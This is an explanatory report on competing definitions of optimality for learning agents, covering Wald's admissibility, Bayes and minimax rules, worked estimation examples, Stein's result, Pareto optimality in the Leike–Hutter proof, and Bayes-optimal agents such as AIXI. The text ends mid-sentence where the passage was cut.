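# Different senses of optimality for decision-making agents, and why no single agent is optimal in all of them

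## Agents, environments and what a definition of optimality has to fix

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards), an agent is anything that repeatedly chooses actions and receives rewards that depend on them. An optimal agent chooses as well as possible. When the agent knows how its environment responds to each action, few would dispute that this means maximizing expected reward. The meaning is less clear when the agent has to learn how its environment responds, because an action that is excellent in one possible environment may be ruinous in another, and the agent cannot tell at first which one it is in.

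Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several standards of optimality for an agent in this position. The agent might count as optimal because no rival beats it everywhere, because it does best on average or in the worst case, because it loses little reward while it learns, or because it eventually acts as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Different agents meet different standards, and meeting one exactly can rule out meeting another.

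### The loop of action, observation and reward

In the general setting, the agent takes an action at each time step and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, likens this exchange to a two-player game in which the agent and its environment take turns. The history is the ordered record of every action, observation and reward so far.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. A policy fully determines how an agent behaves, so this report uses "agent" and "policy" interchangeably. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, based on the history and the agent's latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations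 come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

The environment's response may depend on the entire history, so this setting includes more familiar problems as special cases. In a multi-armed bandit, there are no observations and each reward depends only on the action just taken. In a Markov decision process, what comes next depends only on the latest observation and action. The general setting also allows traps, which are parts of an environment that the agent cannot leave and where high reward is no longer attainable. The setting still makes the simplifying assumption that the agent is outside the environment and affects it only through actions. Leike notes that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false of real-world agents, which are part of the world they act in.

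### Value and the effective horizon

An endless run of rewards can have an infinite sum, so total reward is not always a usable score. The usual remedy is discounting. Each step $k$ receives a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$, and the weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$, is the expected weighted sum of the rewards still to come, divided by the weight still to come:

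$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and the expectation is over all futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ can produce together. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

Geometric discounting, the most common kind, sets $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ is $10 \times 0.9^t$, and the value is one tenth of $r_t + 0.9\,r_{t+1} + 0.81\,r_{t+2} + \dots$. A reward of 1 at every step has value 1, and a single reward of 1 at the next step has value 0.1. Ten steps with no reward, followed by a reward of 1 at every step after that, have value $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

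The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the discount weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 29 steps carry 95% of it and the next 44 carry 99%; at $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching 99% takes 459 steps. An agent that plans only as far as its effective horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most the fraction of weight it ignores. Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same length as the agent ages. If the weights instead fall as $1/k^2$, the 99% horizon at step $t$ is roughly $99t$, by a formula that Leike tabulates, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. The horizon matters for exploration because it determines how long a trial has to last before the agent can see whether it was worthwhile.

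### The optimal policy when the environment is known

The optimal value in an environment is the highest value any policy can attain, and a policy is optimal in that environment if it attains the optimal value after every history. If there are finitely many actions and observations, the rewards are bounded and the total weight is finite, then at least one deterministic policy is optimal. In principle one can find such a policy by working backwards from the horizon, choosing the best action at each of the agent's turns and averaging over the possible responses at each of the environment's turns.

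Even here, which policy is optimal depends on the discounting. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.5 at every step, or receive nothing for five steps and then 1 forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$ waiting is worth $0.9^5$, about 0.59, so the optimal policy waits. At $\gamma = 0.8$ waiting is worth about 0.33, so the optimal policy takes the steady reward. Once the discounting is fixed, it is clear what the agent should be looking for, though finding it may take an enormous calculation in a realistic problem.

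The backward calculation, however, needs the environment's probabilities as an input. An agent that has to learn has only its history, which is empty at the first step. Its first action, or its probabilities for that action, must therefore be the same in every environment it might face. If those environments require different first actions, the agent is bound to choose badly in some of them. Experience helps later, but it depends on the agent's choices, and learning what an action does may require taking an action that is inferior in the agent's actual environment.

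### Two doors

A very small problem is enough to prove this observation. An agent faces two doors and must pick one at the first step. In environment A, the left door leads to reward 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to reward 0 forever. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. The agent's later actions have no effect on its reward.

Every policy picks the left door with some probability $p$. Its initial value is $p$ in environment A and $1-p$ in environment B, while the optimal value is 1 in both. The policy is therefore optimal in A only if $p = 1$ and in B only if $p = 0$, so no policy is optimal in every environment of a collection that includes these two. This is true however the policy arrives at $p$, so more computing power or a cleverer design cannot change the result.

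Letting the agent change doors reduces how much it can lose, but its ignorance of the environment still makes some loss unavoidable. Suppose the agent picks a door afresh at every step and receives only that step's reward. An agent that opens the left door once, and from then on keeps to whichever door pays, has value 1 in environment A and, at $\gamma = 0.9$, value 0.9 in environment B. This is far better than when the choice was final, but still not optimal in B. The first step carries one tenth of the weight, so a policy that opens the left door first with probability $p$ has value at most $0.9 + 0.1p$ in A and $1 - 0.1p$ in B, even if it always chooses correctly afterwards. The two values sum to at most 1.9, while optimality in both environments would require 2.

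Leike examines eight candidate notions of optimality for learning agents. He discards the demand that a policy attain the highest possible value in the true environment, whichever environment that is. He also discards the stronger demand for a reward of 1 at every step, which fails wherever no action earns full reward.

### Four choices

We still have to decide which shortfalls to tolerate. Leike formulates the general problem as choosing a policy that maximizes expected reward in any environment from a given class. He deliberately leaves open how to weigh more reward in some environments against less in others. Turning this problem into a definition of optimality requires four decisions.

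The definition must specify which environments count. If environment A is the only possibility, the left door is optimal, but that answer no longer holds if environment B is also possible. Classes in the literature range from simple bandits to every environment that a computer program could simulate. Leike considers it a weak assumption that a class as large as the latter contains the true environment, since a broad class is less likely to leave it out. But a standard that some policy can meet for bandits may be impossible to meet for the broader class, and another standard may become so lax that every policy meets it.

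A definition of optimality must also specify how to combine results across environments. A policy has one value for each environment, and in the two-door problem these values are $(p, 1-p)$. One way to reduce them to a single score is to take a weighted average. The agent fixes the weights, called its prior, before it observes anything. Aslanides recommends giving no environment a weight of zero, because later evidence could never raise it, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also gives every environment in the class a positive weight. With weight 0.7 on environment A, the average is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent always goes left.

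Another way to combine the list is to consider only the environment in which the policy does worst, which requires no prior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, treats the choice between averaging over a prior and limiting the greatest shortfall as an instance of the long-standing difference between Bayesian and frequentist statistics. One can also leave the list uncombined and either compare policies environment by environment or require a policy to pass some test in each environment.

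A definition of optimality also has to fix the time from which performance counts. When the agent can pick a door afresh at every step, the policy of trying the left door and then keeping to the one that pays is suboptimal in environment B at the first step but optimal from the second step on. It fails a standard that counts performance from the beginning but meets one that considers only eventual performance. A definition can use the value at the outset, the value after every history, the limit as time goes on, or the total over a stated number of steps. Ignoring the early steps avoids penalizing agents for mistakes they make while learning, but Leike points out that it makes any finite number of steps irrelevant, so that the agent "can be arbitrarily lazy".

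Finally, a definition needs a standard of comparison. The obvious one is the best policy for the true environment, but that policy can start either from the agent's current history or from the first step. These two standards give very different results in the original two-door problem, where the choice of door is irrevocable. An agent that has gone through the wrong door does as well as an informed agent starting from the same history, because no agent can earn any reward behind that door. But at every later step it falls another unit of reward behind an informed agent that chose its own door at the first step.

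The standard can also be less demanding. Regret is the reward an agent forgoes by not having followed a better policy. Its definition differs from setting to setting, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that the comparison is generally with the best policy in some specified class. A weaker standard can allow a guarantee that holds in more environments. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, describes this trade-off between two approaches to prediction. Methods that combine the advice of a set of experts perform well in any environment, but only relative to those experts. Solomonoff's universal predictor, which averages over all computable explanations of the data, competes with every other predictor, but only in expectation and only if the data come from a computable source.

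The main criteria each leave the class of environments open, to be filled in as the problem requires, and differ in the other three respects:

| Criterion | Results across environments | When performance counts | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Kept separate | From the first step | Every other policy |
| Bayes optimality | Average, with the prior's weights | After every history | Every other policy |
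| Minimax | Worst case only | From the first step | Every other policy's worst case |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Each environment must pass | In the limit | Best informed policy, from the agent's own history |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Each environment must pass | In the limit, for the average gap over time | Best informed policy, from the agent's own history |
| Low regret | Each environment must pass, or worst case only | Every step up to a given number | Best policy for the true environment, from the first step |

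### Where the question arose

Much of this vocabulary comes from statistics. From 1939 onwards, Abraham Wald developed a general theory of decisions under uncertainty that covered both estimation and hypothesis testing. In this theory, a statistician chooses a decision procedure without knowing the true value of some parameter. The procedure's expected loss, which Wald called its risk, depends on that value. The unknown parameter corresponds to the environment, the procedure to the policy, and the risk to value with the sign reversed. Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) defined a Bayes solution as a procedure that minimizes expected risk under a given prior. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treated Bayes solutions together with minimax solutions and admissible procedures, which is what statisticians call Pareto-optimal ones.

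Bandit problems added the difficulty that the agent's own choices determine what it learns. Thompson proposed a rule for them in 1933, and they remain the simplest setting in which an agent must choose between using the arm that looks best and trying one it knows less about. It is easy to design a bandit policy that eventually performs close to optimally, so research concentrates on how much reward the agent loses before then.

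Hutter studied agents that might face any computable environment. His agent AIXI does best on average under a prior over all such environments, and *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* showed that such Bayesian agents are Pareto optimal. By 2009, Hutter wrote that the major problem was finding a "sufficiently strong but still satisfiable optimality notion", rather than proving optimality. He listed candidates from statistics, including consistency, efficiency, convergence in finite time or in the limit, and Pareto optimality, and judged some stronger than necessary and others weaker than desirable. One could also declare AIXI optimal by construction, since it maximizes expected reward under its prior. Hutter called this the "easy way out", because it leaves open how much an agent loses by not knowing the true environment. He considered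 the meaning of optimality the most important, least defined and probably hardest of the open questions about AIXI's optimality.

The two-door example shows why it is hard to find a notion of optimality that is both strong and satisfiable. Optimality in both environments is a strong requirement, but no policy meets it. Every policy in this problem is Pareto optimal, because any change in $p$ that helps in one environment hurts in the other. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) repeated Hutter's question as an open one, and Leike left it unanswered after examining the candidates a year later.

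## Undominated, best on average, best in the worst case: three criteria in a single decision

The agent in the two-door problem has to choose before it has learned anything. Statisticians usually study an easier problem, in which the agent sees the data first and then makes a single decision. The decision doesn't affect the data, so there is nothing to explore and there are no traps. Even so, the rule that does best on average can differ from the rule that does best in the worst case, and neither necessarily beats a third, more obvious rule in every state of the world.

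### Wald's framework

In Wald's framework, the unknown parameter is a state $\theta$ from a known set, and it determines the probabilities of the data $x$. A decision rule $\delta$ assigns a decision, or a probability for each decision, to every possible $x$. If $L(\theta, d)$ is the loss from making decision $d$ in state $\theta$, the rule's risk, or expected loss, is

$$R(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(\theta,\delta(X))\big].$$

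Wald also included the expected cost of gathering data, because he let the statistician decide in stages what to observe next. If the amount of data is fixed, this cost is the same for every rule and can be left out.

Wald thought it reasonable to judge a rule entirely by its risk function, which gives the rule's risk in each state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. A Bayes rule for a prior $\pi$ has the lowest average risk, weighted by $\pi$, and a minimax rule has the lowest worst-case risk, $\sup_\theta R(\theta,\delta)$.

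Wald gives an example of an inadmissible rule. A statistician takes nine measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and has to decide whether its mean is negative. A mistake carries a loss of 0 if the true mean is within some small distance of zero, and a loss of 1 otherwise. One rule uses the sign of the average measurement and another uses the sign of the median. If the true mean is 0.5, the average has the wrong sign about 6.7% of the time and the median about 11%. The average also has the wrong sign less often at every other true mean where a mistake carries a loss, so the rule based on the median is inadmissible.

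However, most pairs of rules have risk functions that cross, so domination does not settle which is better. Wald wrote that a prior often does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter. He considered a minimax rule generally reasonable in those cases. He studied Bayes rules mainly because his central theorems required them.

### Sixteen trials

Suppose an experimenter observes $x$ successes in 16 independent trials, each with the same unknown probability of success $p$, and has to estimate $p$. The loss is the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the observed proportion, $x/16$. Two alternatives pull the estimate towards one half. Adding two imaginary trials with one success gives $(x+1)/18$, and adding four with two successes gives $(x+2)/20$.

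All three have the form $(x+a)/(16+2a)$, with $a$ equal to 0, 1 or 2. Under squared error, risk is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. The variance is $16p(1-p)/(16+2a)^2$ and the bias is $a(1-2p)/(16+2a)$. Since $(1-2p)^2 = 1-4p(1-p)$, the risk is

$$R(p)=\frac{a^2+(16-4a^2)\,p(1-p)}{(16+2a)^2}.$$

The risk of $x/16$ is $p(1-p)/16$, and the risk of $(x+1)/18$ is $(1+12p(1-p))/324$. For $(x+2)/20$ the terms in $p$ cancel, so the risk is $4/400 = 0.01$ for every $p$.

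The quantity $p(1-p)$ averages $1/6$ when every $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and it peaks at $1/4$ when $p = 1/2$. Substituting these two numbers gives the average and worst risks:

| Estimate | Average risk, uniform prior | Worst risk | Values of $p$ where it has the lowest risk of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x/16$ | 1/96, about 0.0104 | 1/64, about 0.0156 | Below 0.14 and above 0.86 |
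| $(x+2)/20$ | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | From 0.25 to 0.75 |
| $(x+1)/18$ | 1/108, about 0.0093 | 1/81, about 0.0123 | From 0.14 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 0.86 |

The estimate $(x+1)/18$ has the lowest average risk under the uniform prior. After $x$ successes, that prior leads to a posterior density proportional to $p^x(1-p)^{16-x}$, which has mean $(x+1)/18$. The posterior mean always minimizes expected squared error.

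The same reasoning shows that $(x+2)/20$ is minimax. It is the posterior mean for a different prior, with density $6p(1-p)$, so no estimate has an average risk below 0.01 under that prior. An estimate's worst risk cannot be lower than its average risk, so no estimate has a worst risk below 0.01 either. UW-Madison's *Minimaxity and admissibility* (2019), a set of lecture slides, gives the general theorem that a Bayes rule with constant risk is minimax.

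Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, identifies the prior behind the minimax estimate as least favorable, meaning that no other prior makes the best achievable average performance worse. With $n$ trials, it is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\sqrt{n}/2$, so it becomes more concentrated around one half as $n$ grows. This makes it hard to interpret as an opinion about $p$, because such an opinion should not depend on how many trials the experimenter plans to run.

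Which estimate has the lowest risk depends on $p$. The risk of $x/16$ is below 0.01 when $p(1-p)$ is below 0.16, that is, when $p$ is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If $p = 0.05$, as it might be for the rate of defects in a factory, the risks are about 0.0030 for $x/16$, 0.0048 for $(x+1)/18$ and 0.0100 for $(x+2)/20$. The minimax estimate, $(x+2)/20$, then has a typical error of 0.1, nearly twice that of the observed proportion, $x/16$. If $p = 0.5$, the order of the three risks is reversed.

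Admissibility does not resolve the disagreement, because all three estimates are admissible. The estimates $(x+1)/18$ and $(x+2)/20$ are each the only Bayes rule for their respective priors. A rule that dominated one of them would have an average risk at least as low, so it would be a second Bayes rule for the same prior. The proof for $x/16$ uses a different loss, the squared error divided by $p(1-p)$. According to the slides from UW-Madison, $x/n$ is the only Bayes rule for the uniform prior under this loss, so no rule dominates it. Dividing every rule's risk at a given $p$ by the same positive number does not change which rules dominate which. This division is impossible at $p=0$ and $p=1$, but $x/16$ has zero risk there, so it is also admissible under ordinary squared error.

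Changing the loss also changes which estimate is minimax. Under the divided loss, $x/16$ has the same risk at every value of $p$ and is the only minimax rule, while the risk of $(x+2)/20$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. An experimenter who wants protection against the worst case must therefore first decide how much an error of a given size matters at each value of $p$.

Some admissible rules are plainly poor. The rule that ignores the data and always answers 1/2 has zero risk when $p = 1/2$. A rule that dominated it would also need zero risk there, and since every number of successes is possible when $p = 1/2$, that rule would have to answer 1/2 every time. The constant answer is therefore admissible, although its worst risk is 0.25 and its average risk under the uniform prior is about 0.083.

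### Letting the number of trials grow

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data accumulate. For $n$ trials, the three estimates naturally generalize to $x/n$, $(x+1)/(n+2)$ and $(x+\sqrt{n}/2)/(n+\sqrt{n})$. Their risks go to zero at every value of $p$, so all three are consistent. A criterion that depends only on the limit therefore cannot distinguish between them.

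Comparing how quickly their risks fall does separate the two estimates. The minimax estimate has risk $1/(4(1+\sqrt{n})^2)$, and the ratio of the risk of the observed proportion $x/n$ to this risk tends to $4p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$ the ratio approaches 0.36, so the minimax estimate eventually has almost three times the risk of $x/n$. The range of $p$ in which the minimax estimate is better also shrinks, from 0.2–0.8 with 16 trials to about 0.29–0.71 with 100 trials and 0.43–0.57 with 10,000. Because the minimax estimate protects against $p = 1/2$, where $x/n$ is least reliable, it is less accurate than $x/n$ at any other fixed value of $p$ once there are enough trials.

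### The complete class theorem

Priors appear even in the justification of the minimax estimate, which does not require the experimenter to hold any. Wald's complete class theorem gives a general reason for this. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it, so a statistician can ignore the rules outside. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, the Bayes rules form a complete class. Wald published an early version in 1947 and extended it to broader conditions in his 1950 book.

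The relationship between admissibility and Bayes optimality is simplest when there are finitely many states and all risks are finite. Every admissible rule is then Bayes for some prior, and every Bayes rule for a prior that gives each state positive weight is admissible, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) summarizes.

A diagram for two states shows why admissible rules must be Bayes. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two states. Choosing at random between two rules produces any point on the line segment between them, so the attainable points form a convex set. If a rule is admissible, no attainable point has lower risk in one state without higher risk in the other. A straight line through the rule's point therefore separates the attainable set from the points that would improve on the rule. This line has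 the equation $w_1R_1+w_2R_2=c$, where neither weight is negative. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are a prior, and the rule minimizes average risk under it. In the original two-door problem, the two values of every policy sum to 1, so every policy is Bayes for the prior that weights the two environments equally.

With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. One version that Duanmu and Roy review requires the states and the possible decisions each to form a closed and bounded set in a Euclidean space. The probabilities of the data must also vary continuously, the loss continuously with the decision, and every rule's risk continuously with the state. The 16-trial problem meets these conditions, since $p$ and its estimate both lie between 0 and 1, so even $x/16$ is Bayes for some prior.

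One such prior puts half its weight on $p=0$ and half on $p=1$. Under this prior the experimenter will see either no successes or 16, and $x/16$ is exactly right in both cases. But so is any other rule that answers 0 after no successes and 1 after 16. One such rule tosses a fair coin in all other cases to choose between 0 and 1. This rule is Bayes for the prior but inadmissible, because each time it tosses the coin, answering 1/2 instead would reduce the expected loss by 1/4, whatever the value of $p$. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) gives two conditions, either of which makes a Bayes rule admissible. The rule may be the only Bayes rule for its prior, or the prior may spread its weight over all the states while the risks are sufficiently continuous.

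An admissible rule also need not be Bayes. Suppose the unknown state is the mean of a normal distribution and can be any real number. The average of the measurements is an admissible estimate under squared error, but it is not Bayes for any prior. It is the limit of the Bayes estimates for wider and wider priors. It also minimizes expected loss if we give equal weight to all intervals of equal length. Those weights have an infinite total, so they are not probabilities, and statisticians call them an improper prior.

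Later theorems restore the connection by including such limits or improper priors, each under its own conditions. According to *Towards Machine Wald* (2015), Le Cam removed the requirement that the set of decisions be compact and allowed losses to be unbounded. Duanmu and Roy removed most of the conditions by allowing priors to assign infinitesimal probabilities. They proved that a rule is Bayes in this extended sense, up to an infinitesimal difference in average risk, exactly when no rival improves on it by some fixed margin in every state.

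A decision problem must have some regularity for any rule to be admissible. Duanmu and Roy give the example of a person who must name a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and then loses that amount. Naming half that number would always lose less, so every choice is inadmissible.

Where the theorem applies, it gives an argument for Bayesian methods that doesn't require treating the prior as a belief. Anyone who uses a rule that is not Bayes for any prior could switch to a Bayes rule that does at least as well in every state and better in some. The theorem does not identify which prior to use, though, and choosing one is most of the practical problem. The estimate $(x+1)/18$ is Bayes for the uniform prior, and the constant answer of 1/2 is Bayes for a prior that is certain that $p=1/2$. The first has a worst-case risk of 0.0123 and the second 0.25. The theorem also does not imply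 that a person who uses an admissible rule holds the corresponding prior, which is only a set of weights that would justify the same rule.

### Stein's result: a standard rule that fails

Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that admissibility excludes one of the most familiar estimates in statistics, though the requirement may seem too weak to exclude anything a sensible person would use.

Suppose we want to estimate $k$ unknown means, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, from one measurement $X_i$ of each. The measurements are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the $k$ squared errors. The standard rule estimates each mean by its own measurement, and its risk is $k$ whatever the means are. The rule is admissible for one or two means but not for three or more.

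James and Stein later gave an explicit rule that dominates it. Their rule multiplies every measurement by the same factor,

$$1-\frac{k-2}{\|X\|^2},$$

where $\|X\|^2$ is the sum of the squared measurements. To see why this helps, replace $k-2$ in the factor by a constant $c$. For $k$ of at least 3, integration by parts gives the risk of the resulting rule as

$$k-\big(2c(k-2)-c^2\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[1/\|X\|^2\big].$$

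The bracket is positive when $c$ lies between 0 and $2(k-2)$, and the risk is then below $k$ whatever the means are. The bracket is largest when $c=k-2$. With ten means, all zero, the James–Stein rule has risk 2 and the standard rule has risk 10. The advantage shrinks as the means move away from zero but never disappears.

The result is surprising because the means need not be related. The improvement is in the total loss, and the expected error for an individual mean can increase. Someone who cares about each error separately therefore has a different decision problem, in which Stein's argument is not a reason to reject the standard rule.

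Stein's result also shows that a minimax rule can be inadmissible. If each mean has an independent normal prior with variance $\tau^2$, the lowest possible average risk is $k\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. This approaches $k$ as $\tau$ grows, so no rule has a worst-case risk below $k$. The standard rule is therefore minimax, and so is the James–Stein rule that dominates it. A minimax rule is guaranteed to be admissible only if it is the only one. The standard rule is also the limit of the Bayes rules for these priors, so a limit of admissible Bayes rules can be inadmissible.

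### Pareto optimality over a class of environments

Pareto optimality applies the test of admissibility to agents, with high value in place of low risk. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ at the first step. A policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal in a class of environments $\mathcal{M}$ if there is no policy $\tilde\pi$ such that

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\ge V^{\pi}_{\nu}\ \text{ for every } \nu\in\mathcal{M}\quad\text{and}\quad V^{\tilde\pi}_{\rho}>V^{\pi}_{\rho}\ \text{ for some } \rho\in\mathcal{M}.$$

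How much this test excludes depends on the class. Suppose the original two-door problem, with its irrevocable choice, has a third door that pays 0.3 at every step in both environment A and environment B. If a policy picks this door with probability $c$, dividing that probability equally between the left and right doors instead would raise its value by $0.5c-0.3c=0.2c$ in both environments. Pareto optimality therefore excludes every policy that ever picks the third door, even though that door might appeal to a cautious agent.

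Adding an environment C, in which the third door gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other two give nothing, makes every policy Pareto optimal, so the criterion no longer helps to choose between them. The change that was an improvement in A and B lowers the value in C by $c$. To do at least as well as the original policy in C, a rival must pick the third door with probability at least $c$. But a policy's values in A and B sum to $1-0.4c$, so a rival that picks the third door more often must do worse in A or in B. The rival must therefore pick it with probability exactly $c$, and it can then match the policy in both A and B only by using the same probabilities for the other doors. This holds however implausible C is, because Pareto optimality does not weight environments by their plausibility.

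In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is also undominated in any class that contains all computable environments. For any policy, the class contains enough environments that favor it, which they call "buddy environments", to prevent any other policy from dominating it. Hutter's earlier result that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

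The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a policy $\pi$ is not Pareto optimal, so some rival $\tilde\pi$ dominates it. The rival has a higher value in at least one environment, so the two policies must behave differently after some history that both can reach, while some discount weight remains. Let $h$ be a shortest such history, ending just before step $k$. The policies behave identically until then, but after $h$ the policy $\pi$ takes some action $\alpha$ with higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does.

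We next construct an environment $\mu$ based on this difference. As long as the agent's actions match those in $h$, the environment produces the observations and rewards recorded in $h$. If the agent follows $h$ and then takes $\alpha$ at step $k$, it receives reward 1 at every step from then on. If it departs from $h$ before step $k$, or takes any other action at step $k$, it receives reward 0 from then on.

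The two policies have the same expected rewards before step $k$ and the same probability, $P(h)$, of producing the history $h$ in $\mu$. They differ only in how likely they are to take $\alpha$ afterwards, so

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\mu}=P(h)\,\big(\pi(\alpha\mid h)-\tilde\pi(\alpha\mid h)\big)\,\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0,$$

where $\Gamma_k$ is the discount weight from step $k$ onwards. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$. But $\mu$ is computable, since a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action. It therefore belongs to the class, and the rival does not dominate $\pi$ after all. The argument works even if $\pi$ itself is not computable, and it works equally well in any larger class, because $\mu$ is still available.

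Leike and Hutter first proved the theorem for deterministic policies, for which $P(h)$ and the difference in probabilities are both 1. Leike extended it to policies that choose at random. His version of $\mu$ does not check the agent's actions before step $k$. Random policies need this check because without it, the two policies might differ in the opposite direction after some other sequence of early actions, and the differences could cancel.

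The 16-trial problem has no counterpart to these made-to-order environments. A single number, $p$, determines both the probabilities of all the data and the loss from every estimate. No value of $p$ favors tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 1 over answering 1/2, so answering 1/2 dominates the coin toss. The class of all computable environments has no such structure connecting what the agent has seen to what its next action will bring. For every finite history and every action, the class contains an environment in which only that action, taken after that history, leads to any further reward. Even a policy that ignores its observations and repeats one action forever is therefore Pareto optimal in this class, much as the constant answer of 1/2 is admissible in the 16-trial problem.

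Restricting the class to simpler environments does not necessarily help. Leike and Hutter point out that $\mu$ is a partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states, a standard model in which observations may not reveal the current state. It needs only enough states to track the agent's progress through $h$, plus one that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives reward 0. Pareto optimality is therefore trivial even for the class of all such processes, which is far smaller than the class of all computable environments.

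## The agent that does best on average under a prior

Even where every policy is Pareto optimal, we can still rank policies by their average value under a prior. In the 16-trial problem, the experimenter only has to find the estimate that does best on average. An agent that acts repeatedly must also consider how each action will change what it knows.

### Planning in the mixture

Suppose the class $\mathcal{M}$ contains a finite or countable number of environments, and the prior gives each environment $\nu$ a positive weight $w(\nu)$. The weights sum to 1. The mixture $\xi$ is the average of all these environments:

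$$\xi(e\mid a)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e\mid a),$$

where $\nu(e\mid a)$ is the probability that $\nu$ responds to the actions $a$ with the observations and rewards $e$.

The weights change with experience, by Bayes' rule. After a history $h$, the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu\mid h)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)},$$

where $\nu(h)$ and $\xi(h)$ are the probabilities of the recorded responses, given the recorded actions. For example, let environment A have weight 0.7 and environment B weight 0.3, and let the left door pay with probability 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B. If the agent opens this door and it pays, the weight of A rises to 0.63/0.72, or 0.875. If it doesn't pay, the weight of A falls to 0.07/0.28, or 0.25.

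A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, with the posterior weights:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes this quantity after every history. Leike points out that the agent could work out the whole plan in advance, because reaching a history does not change what the agent had planned to do there.

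The plan covers every possible history, so it takes into account how the agent would use anything it might learn. Suppose the agent knows that one door gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. A second, untested door gives a reward that is either always 1 or always 0, and the agent assigns weight $q$ to the better possibility. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the untested door once and then keeping to the better door is worth $q + 0.54(1-q)$.

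At $q = 0.2$ this comes to 0.632, so the agent tries the untested door, even though its expected reward at the next step is only 0.2. Trying it lowers the expected reward by 0.4 at that step, which has one tenth of the total weight, so the weighted loss is 0.04. There is also a 0.2 chance of gaining 0.4 at every later step. These steps have nine tenths of the weight, so the expected weighted gain is 0.072. The agent needs no separate bonus for curiosity, because the plan's value already includes the value of information.

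The trial is worthwhile whenever $q$ exceeds about 0.13. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the agent has less time to benefit from a discovery, and $q$ has to exceed about 0.43. At $q = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ the trial is worth 0.586, so the agent stays with the known door. Opening that door provides no evidence about the other one, so $q$ remains at 0.1 and the agent never tries the untested door.

### AIXI and universal intelligence

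AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a particular class and prior. The class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, which includes all computable environments. The prior gives each environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$ on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. An environment therefore gets 1/1024 the weight of one whose shortest program is 10 bits shorter. Feeding the machine random bits as its program and recording how it responds to the agent's actions gives an equivalent mixture.

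No program can compute AIXI's actions exactly, so it serves as a theoretical ideal. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) described AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters and claimed there were strong arguments that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

Legg and Hutter later proposed a measure of intelligence that makes part of this claim precise. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions and arrived at the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they represented that ability by a policy's value and weighted each environment by its simplicity:

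$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

The original measure used computable environments with bounded total reward and no explicit discounting. With discounted value and AIXI's class of environments, the sum equals $V^\pi_\xi$ at the first step. AIXI therefore has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence, but this is nearly true by definition, because this version of the measure is the quantity that AIXI maximizes.

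Another apparently separate criterion also reduces to this quantity. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter called a policy $\pi$ balanced Pareto optimal if, for every rival $\tilde\pi$,

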